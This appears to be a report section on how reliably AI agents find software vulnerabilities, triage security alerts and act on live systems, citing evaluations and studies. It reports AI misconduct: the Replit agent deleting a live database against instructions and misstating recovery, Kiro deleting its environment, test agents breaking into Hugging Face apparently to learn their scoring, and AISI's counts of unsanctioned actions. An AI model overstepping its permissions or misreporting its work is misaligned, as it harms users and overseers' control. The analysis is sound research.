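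According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), only a few months earlier open-source projects mostly saw AI bug reports as "unwanted slop". Anyone could easily get a model to write a plausible but wrong report, which maintainers then had to spend much time and effort disproving.

Part of the rise from 22 to 271 flaws came from a better harness, which writes and runs test cases to separate real bugs from false alarms. daily.dev's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Mozilla's post, explains that the engineers built on their existing tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes. They first ran the harness with Opus 4.6, on many machines in parallel, and later with Mythos Preview. Because the model also improved, the totals don't show how much each contributed. Mozilla rated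 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

These successes don't show how many flaws the model missed. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". One way to check such a claim is to search the same code twice and compare the results. Suppose the first search finds 200 flaws and the second finds 100, of which 50 were already on the first list. The first search caught half of what the second one found, so it probably caught about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 400. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, and comparing the two lists wouldn't reveal the error.

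### A simulated attack in 32 steps

An attacker usually has to find and use several weaknesses in a row. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well models can do this. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Mythos Preview as a step up from its predecessors. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

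In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. AISI also reports that the newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes would turn up by chance about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is additional evidence that the newer version is stronger.

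Long attacks are also sensitive to small changes in reliability. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. To finish with probability $P$, an agent then has to succeed at each step with probability $P^{1/32}$:

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963, \qquad 0.6^{1/32} \approx 0.984.$$

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 96.3% to 98.4% completes twice as many attacks. These numbers are only an illustration, since real agents can retry a step, but they show why a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap.

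The simulated networks are small, and the agent starts with access to one of them. They also have no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. An agent can make mistakes there that might get it caught in a real company.

### When the model gets the right code

Anthropic demonstrated what Mythos Preview could do partly with a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A function copied data from a network message into a 128-byte space. Only 96 of those bytes were free, but the function accepted up to 400. An attacker could therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and take control of the machine.

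Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing system, gave the function to eight small or cheap models, told them that the data came from the network and asked them to find security problems. Each model found the flaw in a single answer. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

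A model that flags all code would also pass this test, but these models also calculated how much space was left in memory, which shows that they had found the specific problem. Seven gave 96 bytes, while DeepSeek R1 gave 88, which Fort considers even closer to the actual layout.

They did much worse on the repaired function, which checks the length before copying. Fort ran both versions up to three times with seven of the models. All 20 answers about the flawed version were right, but 13 of the 19 about the repaired version reported a flaw that wasn't there. In the terms of the car-wash tests, the models' selectivity was

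$$S = 1 - \frac{13}{19} \approx 0.32.$$

The program stores the length in a variable that can't hold negative values, but their most common argument was that an attacker could bypass the check by entering a negative length.

Two other tests produced different rankings. In the first, a short Java program builds a list of the word "safe", the user's input and the word "moresafe", in that order. It deletes the first item, then uses the second of the remaining two in a database query. That item is "moresafe", so the user's input never reaches the database. Fort would expect a junior analyst to get this right, but many large models reported a critical flaw.

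The second was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Computers number the data they send, and the numbers start again from zero after they reach a maximum. An attacker can crash the system by choosing a number about half the range away, which passes two checks that no number should be able to pass together.

| | Java list | FreeBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD code | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
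| GPT-OSS-120B | Wrong | Found | Right in 3 of 3 runs | Fully explained |
| Qwen3 32B | Right in 3 of 4 runs | Found | Right in 2 of 3 | Called the code robust |
| Kimi K2 | Right | Found | Wrong in 3 of 3 | Partly explained |
| DeepSeek R1 | Right in 4 of 4 runs | Found | Wrong in 3 of 3 | Dismissed the decisive step |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Right | Found | Wrong in 3 of 3 | Missed |

GPT-OSS-120B explained a subtle flaw that had survived for 27 years and proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD's developers made, yet it couldn't follow three items through a list in a Java program. This is an example of jagged capability in a security task. A team that tested the model on the OpenBSD code first would reasonably, but wrongly, trust it with the Java program.

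Fort acknowledges that he had done most of the search before the models started, and that a large project can have hundreds of thousands of files. For the OpenBSD test, he also advised the models to consider what happens when the numbers start again. But he argues that a good harness, including Anthropic's, does this narrowing anyway.

A harness can narrow the search by ranking files, but most of the functions it passes on will still be harmless. If a model wrongly flags just 5% of 10,000 harmless functions, the team gets 500 false reports. The models Fort tested wrongly flagged about two thirds of the repaired code. That code was unusually hard to judge because it differed from the flawed code by a single check, but the result still makes 5% look optimistic for these models without a further filter.

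Another company, Vidoc Security, ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 inside an open-source coding agent, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* summarises the results. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. In every run, both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library that had accepted a forged certificate. In wolfSSL, a similar library, both looked at the right code but misread the rule it was supposed to follow. Scanning cost less than $30 per file, which is cheap for one suspicious file, but 10,000 files at $30 each would cost $300,000.

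Mythos Preview also found less in code that other tools had already searched. In curl, the data-transfer tool, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, Epoch AI reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI scanners had. Epoch AI infers that the earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. Curl may also have flaws that none of these tools can detect.

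### Small changes to the program

The AI searches of Firefox and curl each examined one program as its developers happened to write it. Programmers often refactor code, which means rearranging it without changing what it does. For instance, they move repeated lines into a shared function or split a long file in two. If a flaw survives refactoring, a reliable scanner should find it both before and after.

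*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. An agent has to produce a proof of concept that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. Companies usually report scores for a version of the benchmark in which the agent also gets a description of the flaw. Epoch AI suspects that leading models have essentially reached the maximum score on this version. Zhu and colleagues used the hardest setting, in which the agent gets only the code and has to find the flaw itself.

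Their first experiment used existing versions of the code, without artificial changes. Developers save their work in steps called commits, and a flaw often survives many commits before someone notices it. The researchers took versions in which an agent had found the flaw, then had the agent search the versions just before and after. They had checked that the original proof of concept still crashed these neighbouring versions. The agent found the flaw in some of them and missed it in others.

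One example comes from Mongoose, a library that lets small devices run a web server. In one version, the code that copies a piece of data was together with the code that transmits it, and the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the company's Codex harness, found the flaw. In the next commit, a developer moved the copying and transmitting into a helper function called `tx_payload`. The program behaved the same and still had the flaw, but two related function calls were now in separate files. The agent didn't connect them and followed a false lead elsewhere in the code until its budget ran out.

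An agent reads a large project in pieces, choosing each piece based on what it has already read. A small change in where something is located can therefore change the agent's first guess, and pursuing a wrong first guess can use up the whole budget. This would explain how such a minor edit could cause complete failure, although one example can't prove it.

### How the rewriting experiment worked

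To test more kinds of change, the researchers collected real ones. They started from a public set of 702,062 commits and kept about 2,000 substantial ones in C and C++, two languages in which memory errors are common. A language model described in general terms what each commit did, such as moving duplicated clean-up code into a helper. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 48 kinds of change and used the 21 most frequent.

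Another AI agent, which wasn't given the flaw's location, then applied each kind of change to the test programs. The researchers rebuilt every program and ran the program's own tests to check that it still behaved the same, though tests can't prove this for every situation. They also replayed the original proof of concept, which showed that the known flaw was still there.

They gave the original and rewritten programs to six combinations of model and harness, with a limit of $2 or 100 steps per attempt.

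| Model and harness | Found in original code | Found after one kind of change, average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 12% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 6% |

The exact figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are 63.3% and 36.8%. All 21 kinds of change lowered its score. The least harmful, which turned classes into simpler data structures, reduced its successes by about an eighth. The most harmful, which replaced manual memory handling with objects that free memory automatically, reduced them by 60%. Applying three kinds of change one after another lowered its success rate to 20.0%.

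GPT-5.6 Sol's worst-case accuracy on these tasks is therefore at most about 20%. A leaderboard would have shown only the 63.3%.

Reformatting the code or removing all comments made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 66.7% with new formatting and 58.3% without comments, but confusing variable names cut it to 23.3%. Large edits weren't consistently more harmful than small ones. The change to memory handling typically affected fewer than 400 lines in three or four files, yet some much larger rewrites did less harm.

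### More time and more reasoning

A bigger budget restored only part of the score the agent lost on rewritten programs, which suggests that they didn't merely take longer to search. Zhu and colleagues tested this on six of the most damaging changes. At the usual limit of $2 per attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly 33 points behind its result on the original code. At $8, it was still 19.8 points behind, so the extra money closed about two fifths of the gap. The average score on rewritten code stopped rising at $4.

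More reasoning helped the agent less on the rewritten code than on the original. Its success rate on the original code rose from 20% without reasoning to 63.3% at the high setting, but it reached only 33.2% on the rewritten code, even at the maximum setting.

The researchers then read the logs of 109 failed attempts, from six tasks that the agent had solved in the original code but mostly failed once the code was rewritten. It ran out of budget in only 20% of them. In the other 80%, it wrote a proof of concept that didn't trigger any vulnerability, and stopped. It wrote an average of 7,091 tokens in failed attempts and 8,685 in successful ones. The agent could test its inputs with a command and had been told to stop once the program crashed, so it was giving up or settling for a wrong answer with budget left.

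A wrong proof of concept is easy to catch, because anyone can run it and see that nothing happens. But the flaw is still in the program, and a team that only looks at confirmed findings would miss it.

### How far to trust the result

The researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve and, to save money, kept only those it had solved within 20 minutes at an extra-high reasoning setting. This selection favours the original code even if refactoring makes flaws no harder to find overall. For example, an agent might be able to find 50 of 100 flaws only in the original programs and the other 50 only in the refactored ones. If researchers kept only the flaws it found in the originals, it would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the refactored programs.

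The agent in this example is extremely brittle, since it misses the flaw in half the programs for reasons unrelated to it. The selection therefore casts doubt on estimates of how much refactoring hides flaws in general, but much less doubt on the conclusion that the agent is sensitive to how the code is written.

Selection could also have favored lucky attempts, but most of that luck would have disappeared in later runs. The researchers repeated their tests of GPT-5.6 Sol up to nine times per task. Its average on the original code stayed between 62% and 65%, and its average on the six most damaging changes stayed 32.8 to 34.8 points lower, which is too stable a difference for a few unlucky runs to explain.

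The other five agents are a useful check because nobody chose the tasks to suit them. They also did worse on the rewritten code, which suggests that refactoring made these flaws harder to find. However, agents trained on much the same public code may have similar strengths, so tasks that suit one may partly suit the others. Since CyberGym uses published flaws, the models may also have memorized some of the original programs.

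A bigger problem is that Zhu and colleagues don't say how many tasks they used to calculate the success rates. Their appendix describes a set of 186, but most rates in the main comparison are multiples of one thirtieth, such as 63.3%, 36.7% and 26.7%, which would fit ten tasks with three attempts each. The cost is also consistent with ten tasks. Thirty attempts on each of 22 versions, by six agents, at up to $2 each, would come to at most about $7,900, and the researchers mention a total of around $10,000. Three attempts at all 186 tasks would have cost up to $147,000. Another table in the appendix lists 17 or 18 samples for each kind of change, but that table is about the size of the edits.

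If there were only ten tasks, a single one could move a score by ten points. Nine attempts per task give a good idea of how the agent does on those ten, but not how it would do on others. The 21 kinds of change don't help much either, because the researchers compared them all with the same original score on nearly the same tasks. The drop from 63% to 37% is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but only weak evidence of how large it is.

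The neighbouring commits strengthen the case in one respect. Human developers wrote them in the course of ordinary work, so the failures can't be due to some oddity in code that an AI agent had rewritten. But these projects, too, were ones in which the agent had succeeded at first, and the published chart gives one result per commit. An agent that finds a flaw 63% of the time would give different results on two attempts at the very same code in up to

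$$2 \times 0.63 \times 0.37 \approx 47\%$$

of cases, if its chances were the same on every task. Some of the changes from success to failure between commits may therefore be chance.

The study also doesn't compare the agent with human reviewers. People find a program harder to follow when its parts are spread across several files, and a reviewer with limited time might also have missed the Mongoose flaw in the later version. An experienced reviewer who had found the flaw in one version would surely recognise it in the next, but the agent started afresh each time. Without results from people working under the same conditions, it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to AI.

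### Agents that repair rewritten programs

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) found much smaller effects in agents that repair bugs. Each agent received a report of a problem in a Python project and had to write a fix that passed the project's tests. The study used 54 problems, four models and two harnesses. The agents attempted every problem 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

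The researchers made random combinations of 14 changes to the code, such as swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming local variables and adding code that never runs. Some additions were decoys. If the problem report mentioned a particular phrase, they put that phrase in useless lines that an agent would find when searching for it.

Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations compared across two harnesses and two sets of problems. The largest average drop was 6.7 points, and only six of the drops were clearly more than chance. If the changes had no effect, fewer than one such result would be expected among 16. Three problems accounted for about two thirds of the largest drop, while many others were unaffected.

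That largest drop was for Claude Opus 4.5 on problems the researchers had selected because Opus 4.5 could solve them, so the drop may be inflated in the same way as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Several differences could explain why these agents coped better. They started with a problem report that described roughly what was wrong, which an agent looking for unknown flaws doesn't have. The programs were in Python instead of C or C++, and most of the changes stayed within a few lines instead of spreading related code across files. Models in AISLE's tests similarly did well once someone had pointed them to the right place.

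On one of the two sets of problems, successful repairs also cost between 4% and 23% more on the rewritten code than on the original. A company that counted only successful repairs would miss this increase. Some agents noticed that the code was odd. One checked the project's history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and undid the change before starting work.

Mahmud and colleagues chose changes at random instead of looking for the most damaging ones. They point out that their results are lower bounds, because an opponent who used the agent's failures to choose the next change could do more harm. Random noise in a picture differs from noise chosen by an attacker in the same way.

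### Accuracy and robustness

No model was consistently the most robust, and the one that lost the fewest points in one setting could lose the most in another. On one set of problems, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B lost only 0.2 points with the simpler harness but 5.5 with the other. A buyer who tests a model with one harness therefore can't assume that the result will hold with another.

Older evidence also suggests that a model's accuracy on normal code is a poor guide to how well that accuracy holds up when the code is altered. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked six language models from 2024 and 2025 and one smaller specialised model whether short pieces of C and C++ code were vulnerable. It then altered the code in ways that left the correct answer the same, such as using misleading names and adding safety checks that did nothing. The models' accuracy on the original code showed little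 correlation with their robustness to the changes. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by about 4% on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 19%. A correlation across only seven models is uncertain, and GPT-4o looked robust partly because its accuracy on some of the original code was already low and could not fall much further. Misleading comments can also steer a model towards the wrong answer.

Accuracy is still useful for choosing a tool. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the six agents ranked in the same order on rewritten code as on the original, even though the two strongest kept the smallest share of their original success (about 58% and 60%, compared with 62% to 70% for the others). Mahmud and colleagues likewise found that the models' ranking by success stayed almost the same on rewritten code. A team choosing one agent can reasonably pick the one with the best score, as long as it doesn't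 expect that score on its own code.

### Attackers have the same problem

An attacker who uses AI to search someone else's software will also miss flaws after a harmless rearrangement of the code. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small company that can't afford to scan all its code could rearrange it to slow attackers down, and use the time to find and repair the flaws.

Researchers tested whether an attacker could undo defenders' changes to code by having GPT-5.6 Sol first rewrite it into a form that made flaws easier to find. When the agent knew which change the defenders had made, rewriting the code raised its success by an average of 25.9 points against artificial changes such as confusing names. Against changes copied from real development, the gain was only 3.5 points, probably because normal-looking code gives the agent few signs of what to reverse.

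The defence has weaknesses that these tests don't cover. The researchers averaged the agent's success over repeated attempts, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt on rewritten code had an independent 36.8% chance of finding the flaw, nine attempts would find it about 98% of the time. The published averages don't show how independent the attempts are, since the agent may fail on the same programs every time. Some changes also helped an agent. Adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. That might be only three extra successes in 30 attempts, but a defender can't be sure that a given rewrite will make a particular attacker's job harder.

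If the software is open source, an attacker can also search an older version from the project's public history, where the flaw might be easier for the agent to find. The attacker could then use the same input against the current version, since the original proof of concept still crashed every rewritten program in the experiment.

Defenders can also scan several older versions of a program along with the latest release, and try every working input on the current program. This gives them more chances to find a flaw that the agent misses in one arrangement of the code. A team that scans only the latest release depends on how the code happens to be arranged that week. Scanning each extra version costs more money, and the extra scans won't help if the agent misses the flaw in every version.

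## How reliably AI judges alerts and acts on live systems

If a scanner misses a flaw, the team can run the scanner again next week, but when someone wrongly closes a security alert, often nobody looks at it again and the intruder stays in the network.

### From alert to response

Large organisations watch their networks from a security operations centre. Computers, mail servers and firewalls record events such as logins and file transfers, and detection rules or learned models raise an alert when something looks suspicious. A central system collects the logs and alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) names threat detection, alert triage and incident response as the centre's core functions. Junior analysts usually do the triage. More experienced colleagues trace what the account or machine did before and after each alert the juniors pass on. If the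 attack is real, the team responds, for instance by locking an account or disconnecting a computer, and then writes a report.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Many used language models to summarise threat news, write search queries or draft incident reports, but most didn't want a model to make the core decisions in detection and analysis. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alerts," one said. However, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated the triage of one kind of alert, triggered when an account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

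An older field study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months suggests the same. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that the analysts mainly wanted help understanding what they were looking at and rarely handed high-stakes decisions to the model.

Security operations centres have a strong reason to hand more work to AI. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) cites internal Microsoft figures showing that organisations face up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. Having an AI system judge alerts imperfectly may still be better than leaving them unread.

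### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks. A triage tool catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts. It therefore raises 9 true warnings and about 100 false ones. The probability that a warning is real is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} \approx 8\%.$$

Harmless alerts are so common that even if the tool caught every attack, only about 9% of its warnings would be real. For half of them to be real at the original catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

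If all ten attacks use a method that the tool always misses, the catch rate falls from 90% to zero, but overall accuracy falls only from 98.99% to 98.90%.

A team that tracked both the tool's accuracy and the number of warnings would see nothing unusual if the tool missed every attack. Warnings would fall from about 109 to about 100, but if false alarms occur independently, their number typically varies by about 10 from one batch of 10,000 to the next.

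The 8% is in a realistic range. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* describes a method that scores each alert by risk, with higher scores for alerts on more important machines, and calls an analyst only when related alerts together suggest a serious risk. One centre that adopted it reported that its "true positive rate", apparently the share of alerts that were real, rose from 7.07% to 33%. That is a big improvement for tired analysts, although about two thirds of the alerts would still be false.

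### Searching for the evidence

Language models can look for further evidence about an alert as well as score it. Some tests make this easy. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 135 alerts and supplied the network traffic file for each, whereas an analyst at work has to decide where to look.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ALERT-BENCH that includes this step. The researchers took four days of recorded activity from a company network under attack and replayed it through Wazuh, which many security teams use to collect and search logs. They sampled 1,247 of the alerts that Wazuh's rules raised, of which 225 belonged to the attack.

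An agent started with a single alert. It could search for related alerts or for events involving a particular user or address, count alerts over a period, and look for unusual patterns. It then had to close the alert or pass it on to an analyst. The correct answers stayed hidden until afterwards.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

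| Approach | How it works | Attacks missed, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 | 65 |
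| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks and answers its own checking questions | 158 | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%, although it used more than six times as many tokens. Running three investigations and taking a vote gave about as many misses as running one, as we would expect if the three tend to make the same mistakes.

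### How the investigations went wrong

The agents missed many attacks after a search returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, although it may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a name.

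Because most alerts are harmless, this habit can look successful. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records correctly closed 937 alerts and missed 211 attacks. So 18.4% of these closed alerts were attacks, nearly the same as the 18.0% in the whole sample, which means the empty searches gave the agents almost no information.

Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved nothing new and only reinterpreted what it already had.

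The agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before passing it on. A careful analyst would investigate more before closing one, since a colleague will probably catch a false alarm but may never see a missed attack.

Whether the AI caught an attack depended heavily on the route its investigation took. All five approaches missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five caught only 32. For each of the other 167, at least one approach caught the attack and at least one missed it, even though they used the same model and could search the same logs. As with the code-scanning agent that missed the Mongoose flaw after a minor edit, the evidence was available but the agent looked in the wrong place.

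### What the remedy changed

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One investigates and proposes a decision. A second challenges the proposal without seeing the first one's private reasoning. A third decides whether to accept the proposal or ask for more evidence, and it needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to pass it on.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and raised 12 false alarms. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with roughly 2 cents for the cheapest of the five approaches. In a second recorded attack on a different network, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

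AIDA missed few attacks because its first agent flagged them, and the debate between agents only reduced false alarms. In the main test, the first agent flagged all 218 attacks that AIDA caught, along with 43 harmless alerts. The deciding agent overturned 31 of the first agent's proposals, all of them to pass on harmless alerts, which cut the false alarms to 12.

That agent used the same model and search tools as ReAct. One likely reason it did so much better is that its instructions describe missing an attack as far worse than raising a false alarm, and warn that a search without results doesn't show an alert is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded attack. They also changed how the agent received its search results, and their tests don't separate the two effects. If the wording accounts for most of the improvement, a security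 team could get much of the benefit with little effort. It would also be worrying, because a few sentences would determine whether an agent misses half of the attack alerts or almost none.

AIDA's remaining errors were also concentrated in the rarer kinds of attack. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of reconnaissance, in which an intruder looks for hidden pages or weak points on a website. AIDA caught 217 of these but only one of the other five. Five cases are too few to prove a consistent weakness, but two of them came from the stage at which the intruder gained more powerful access, and AIDA missed one of those.

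The comparison of the five approaches used only GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, so current models may well make fewer errors. AIDA's results depended heavily on which model it used. On a sample with 54 attack alerts, it caught 50 with GPT-4.1, 50 with a small Qwen model (9 billion parameters), and 33 with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

Attacks also made up a far larger share of the test than of a normal day's alerts. In the test, almost 95% of AIDA's warnings were real. If AIDA kept the same error rates on the 10,000 alerts with ten attacks, it would catch nearly all ten but raise about 117 false alarms, so only 7.6% of its warnings would be real.

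### Other tests, and evidence from customers

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services, their employer, and it did much better than the five basic approaches. They restaged 129 patterns from past security cases in controlled cloud accounts and varied the details to make 794 test cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 26.6% of the harmless cases. They estimate that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 20% to 30% of harmless alerts. However, those estimates come from the records of working centres, so the analysts and the agent didn't judge the same cases.

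The average hides large differences. On alerts about malicious files, the agent correctly dismissed just 47.8% of the harmless cases, probably because the cloud logs contain little about what happens inside a machine. (The results by type of attack add up to about 100 false alarms, although the paper's total is 85, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

The agent also found only 41.9% of the evidence that went beyond the alert, so it could reach the right verdict without knowing the extent of the attack. A team that learns of only one of three stolen accounts will lock that one, and the intruder will still have access to the other two.

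In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on records of investigations from working security operations centres. A single agent with search tools had a false-positive rate of 24.9%, compared with 14.2% for a group of specialised agents. The group took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds. Some of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company. The paper doesn't define false positives clearly enough for its rates to be compared with Amazon's.

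The best field evidence comes from an agent that Microsoft runs for tens of thousands of customers. After other software has triaged an incident and marked it as important, the agent looks for malicious activity that the existing alerts missed. It builds a timeline from the logs, proposes both malicious and innocent explanations, and collects evidence for and against each. It found something new and raised its own alert in about 15% of incidents. A typical investigation took 28 minutes and cost $2.04 in tokens.

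Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% correct. This is about ten times the share of real warnings in the example with 10,000 alerts. The main reason is probably that the agent examines incidents already under suspicion, which are much more likely to involve an attack than a random alert is. Customers graded only some of the alerts, and they may have been more willing to grade obvious ones.

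Customers graded only the alerts they saw, so their grades don't measure how much the agent missed. To measure this, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, removed the alerts for one phase of the attack at a time, and checked whether the agent could recover the hidden activity. With GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one behind the graded alerts, 97% of the agent's findings were correct, but it recovered only about two thirds of what was hidden. Customers should therefore take this agent's alerts seriously, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the rest of the incident is harmless.

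Microsoft built and evaluated the system itself, and it leaves the problem of attackers who shape the logs to mislead the agent for future work. This could include prompt injection, although the agent has some protection against it.

### When the AI can act

A wrong judgement does more damage if the AI can act on it. One practitioner told Thurner and colleagues that a model "kept flagging our nightly backup jobs as suspicious", since a large encrypted transfer at night looks like data theft. An analyst could dismiss that warning in seconds, but a model with permission to block the transfer would have left the company without fresh backups.

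Practitioners disagreed about whether to give models such permissions. One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Both could be right, depending on the action. In the example with 10,000 alerts, a tool that responded automatically to every warning would act against about 100 harmless targets. That would be a nuisance if the tool only locked accounts, but it could shut down a business if the tool disconnected servers.

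Some designers restrict what the model decides. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) respond to known threat patterns with fixed rules and to other threats with a language model. They warn that a language model with unconstrained actions can introduce "significant operational risk".

The best-known accident of this kind involved an AI coding agent made by Replit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies, and wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases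 from live ones.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025, when its coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, interrupting one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an employee had given the tool broader access than intended. The two explanations are compatible, since the agent chose a drastic action and its permissions allowed it.

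Neither agent was defending a network, but a defensive agent that removes an intruder's files or rebuilds an infected server needs similar powers, so it could make similar mistakes.

### Brittleness and overreach

In July 2026, AI agents did serious damage without failing at any easy task. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and they were supposed to stay isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

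METR, which tests advanced AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Breaking into a real company takes considerable skill, but these agents had no permission to do it. This is *overreach*, where an agent does something its task or permissions don't cover, and it is a different problem from brittleness.

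Britain's AISI has also recorded overreach in tests. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, and the rate for an agent on an ordinary company network could be quite different. At a rate of 8%, 50 independent tasks would have about a 98% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action.

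A model that mistakes a backup for data theft and blocks the transfer is brittle, but it hasn't overreached if the company allowed it to block transfers. An agent can also overreach when all its judgements are right. For example, a company might ask an agent to investigate a suspicious login, and the agent might correctly trace the intruder to a supplier's network, then break in and delete the stolen files, though it had no authority to enter that network.

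Some cases involve both. Replit's agent ignored an instruction that any human assistant would have understood, which looks like brittleness, and it also did something its user had forbidden. What it did didn't help with its job, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for something that would help them in their test.

Overreach is a separate reason for distrust because greater capability doesn't remove it. A brittle agent becomes safer if its developers teach it to recognise backups. For overreach, let $q$ be the probability that an agent attempts something outside its task, and $c$ the probability that the attempt succeeds. The probability of a successful unsanctioned action is then

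$$q \times c.$$

If $q$ stays at 8% while a more capable model raises $c$ from 10% to 90%, successful unsanctioned actions become nine times as frequent. Developers have to lower $q$ separately, because a model that gets better at hacking doesn't automatically get better at staying within its instructions.

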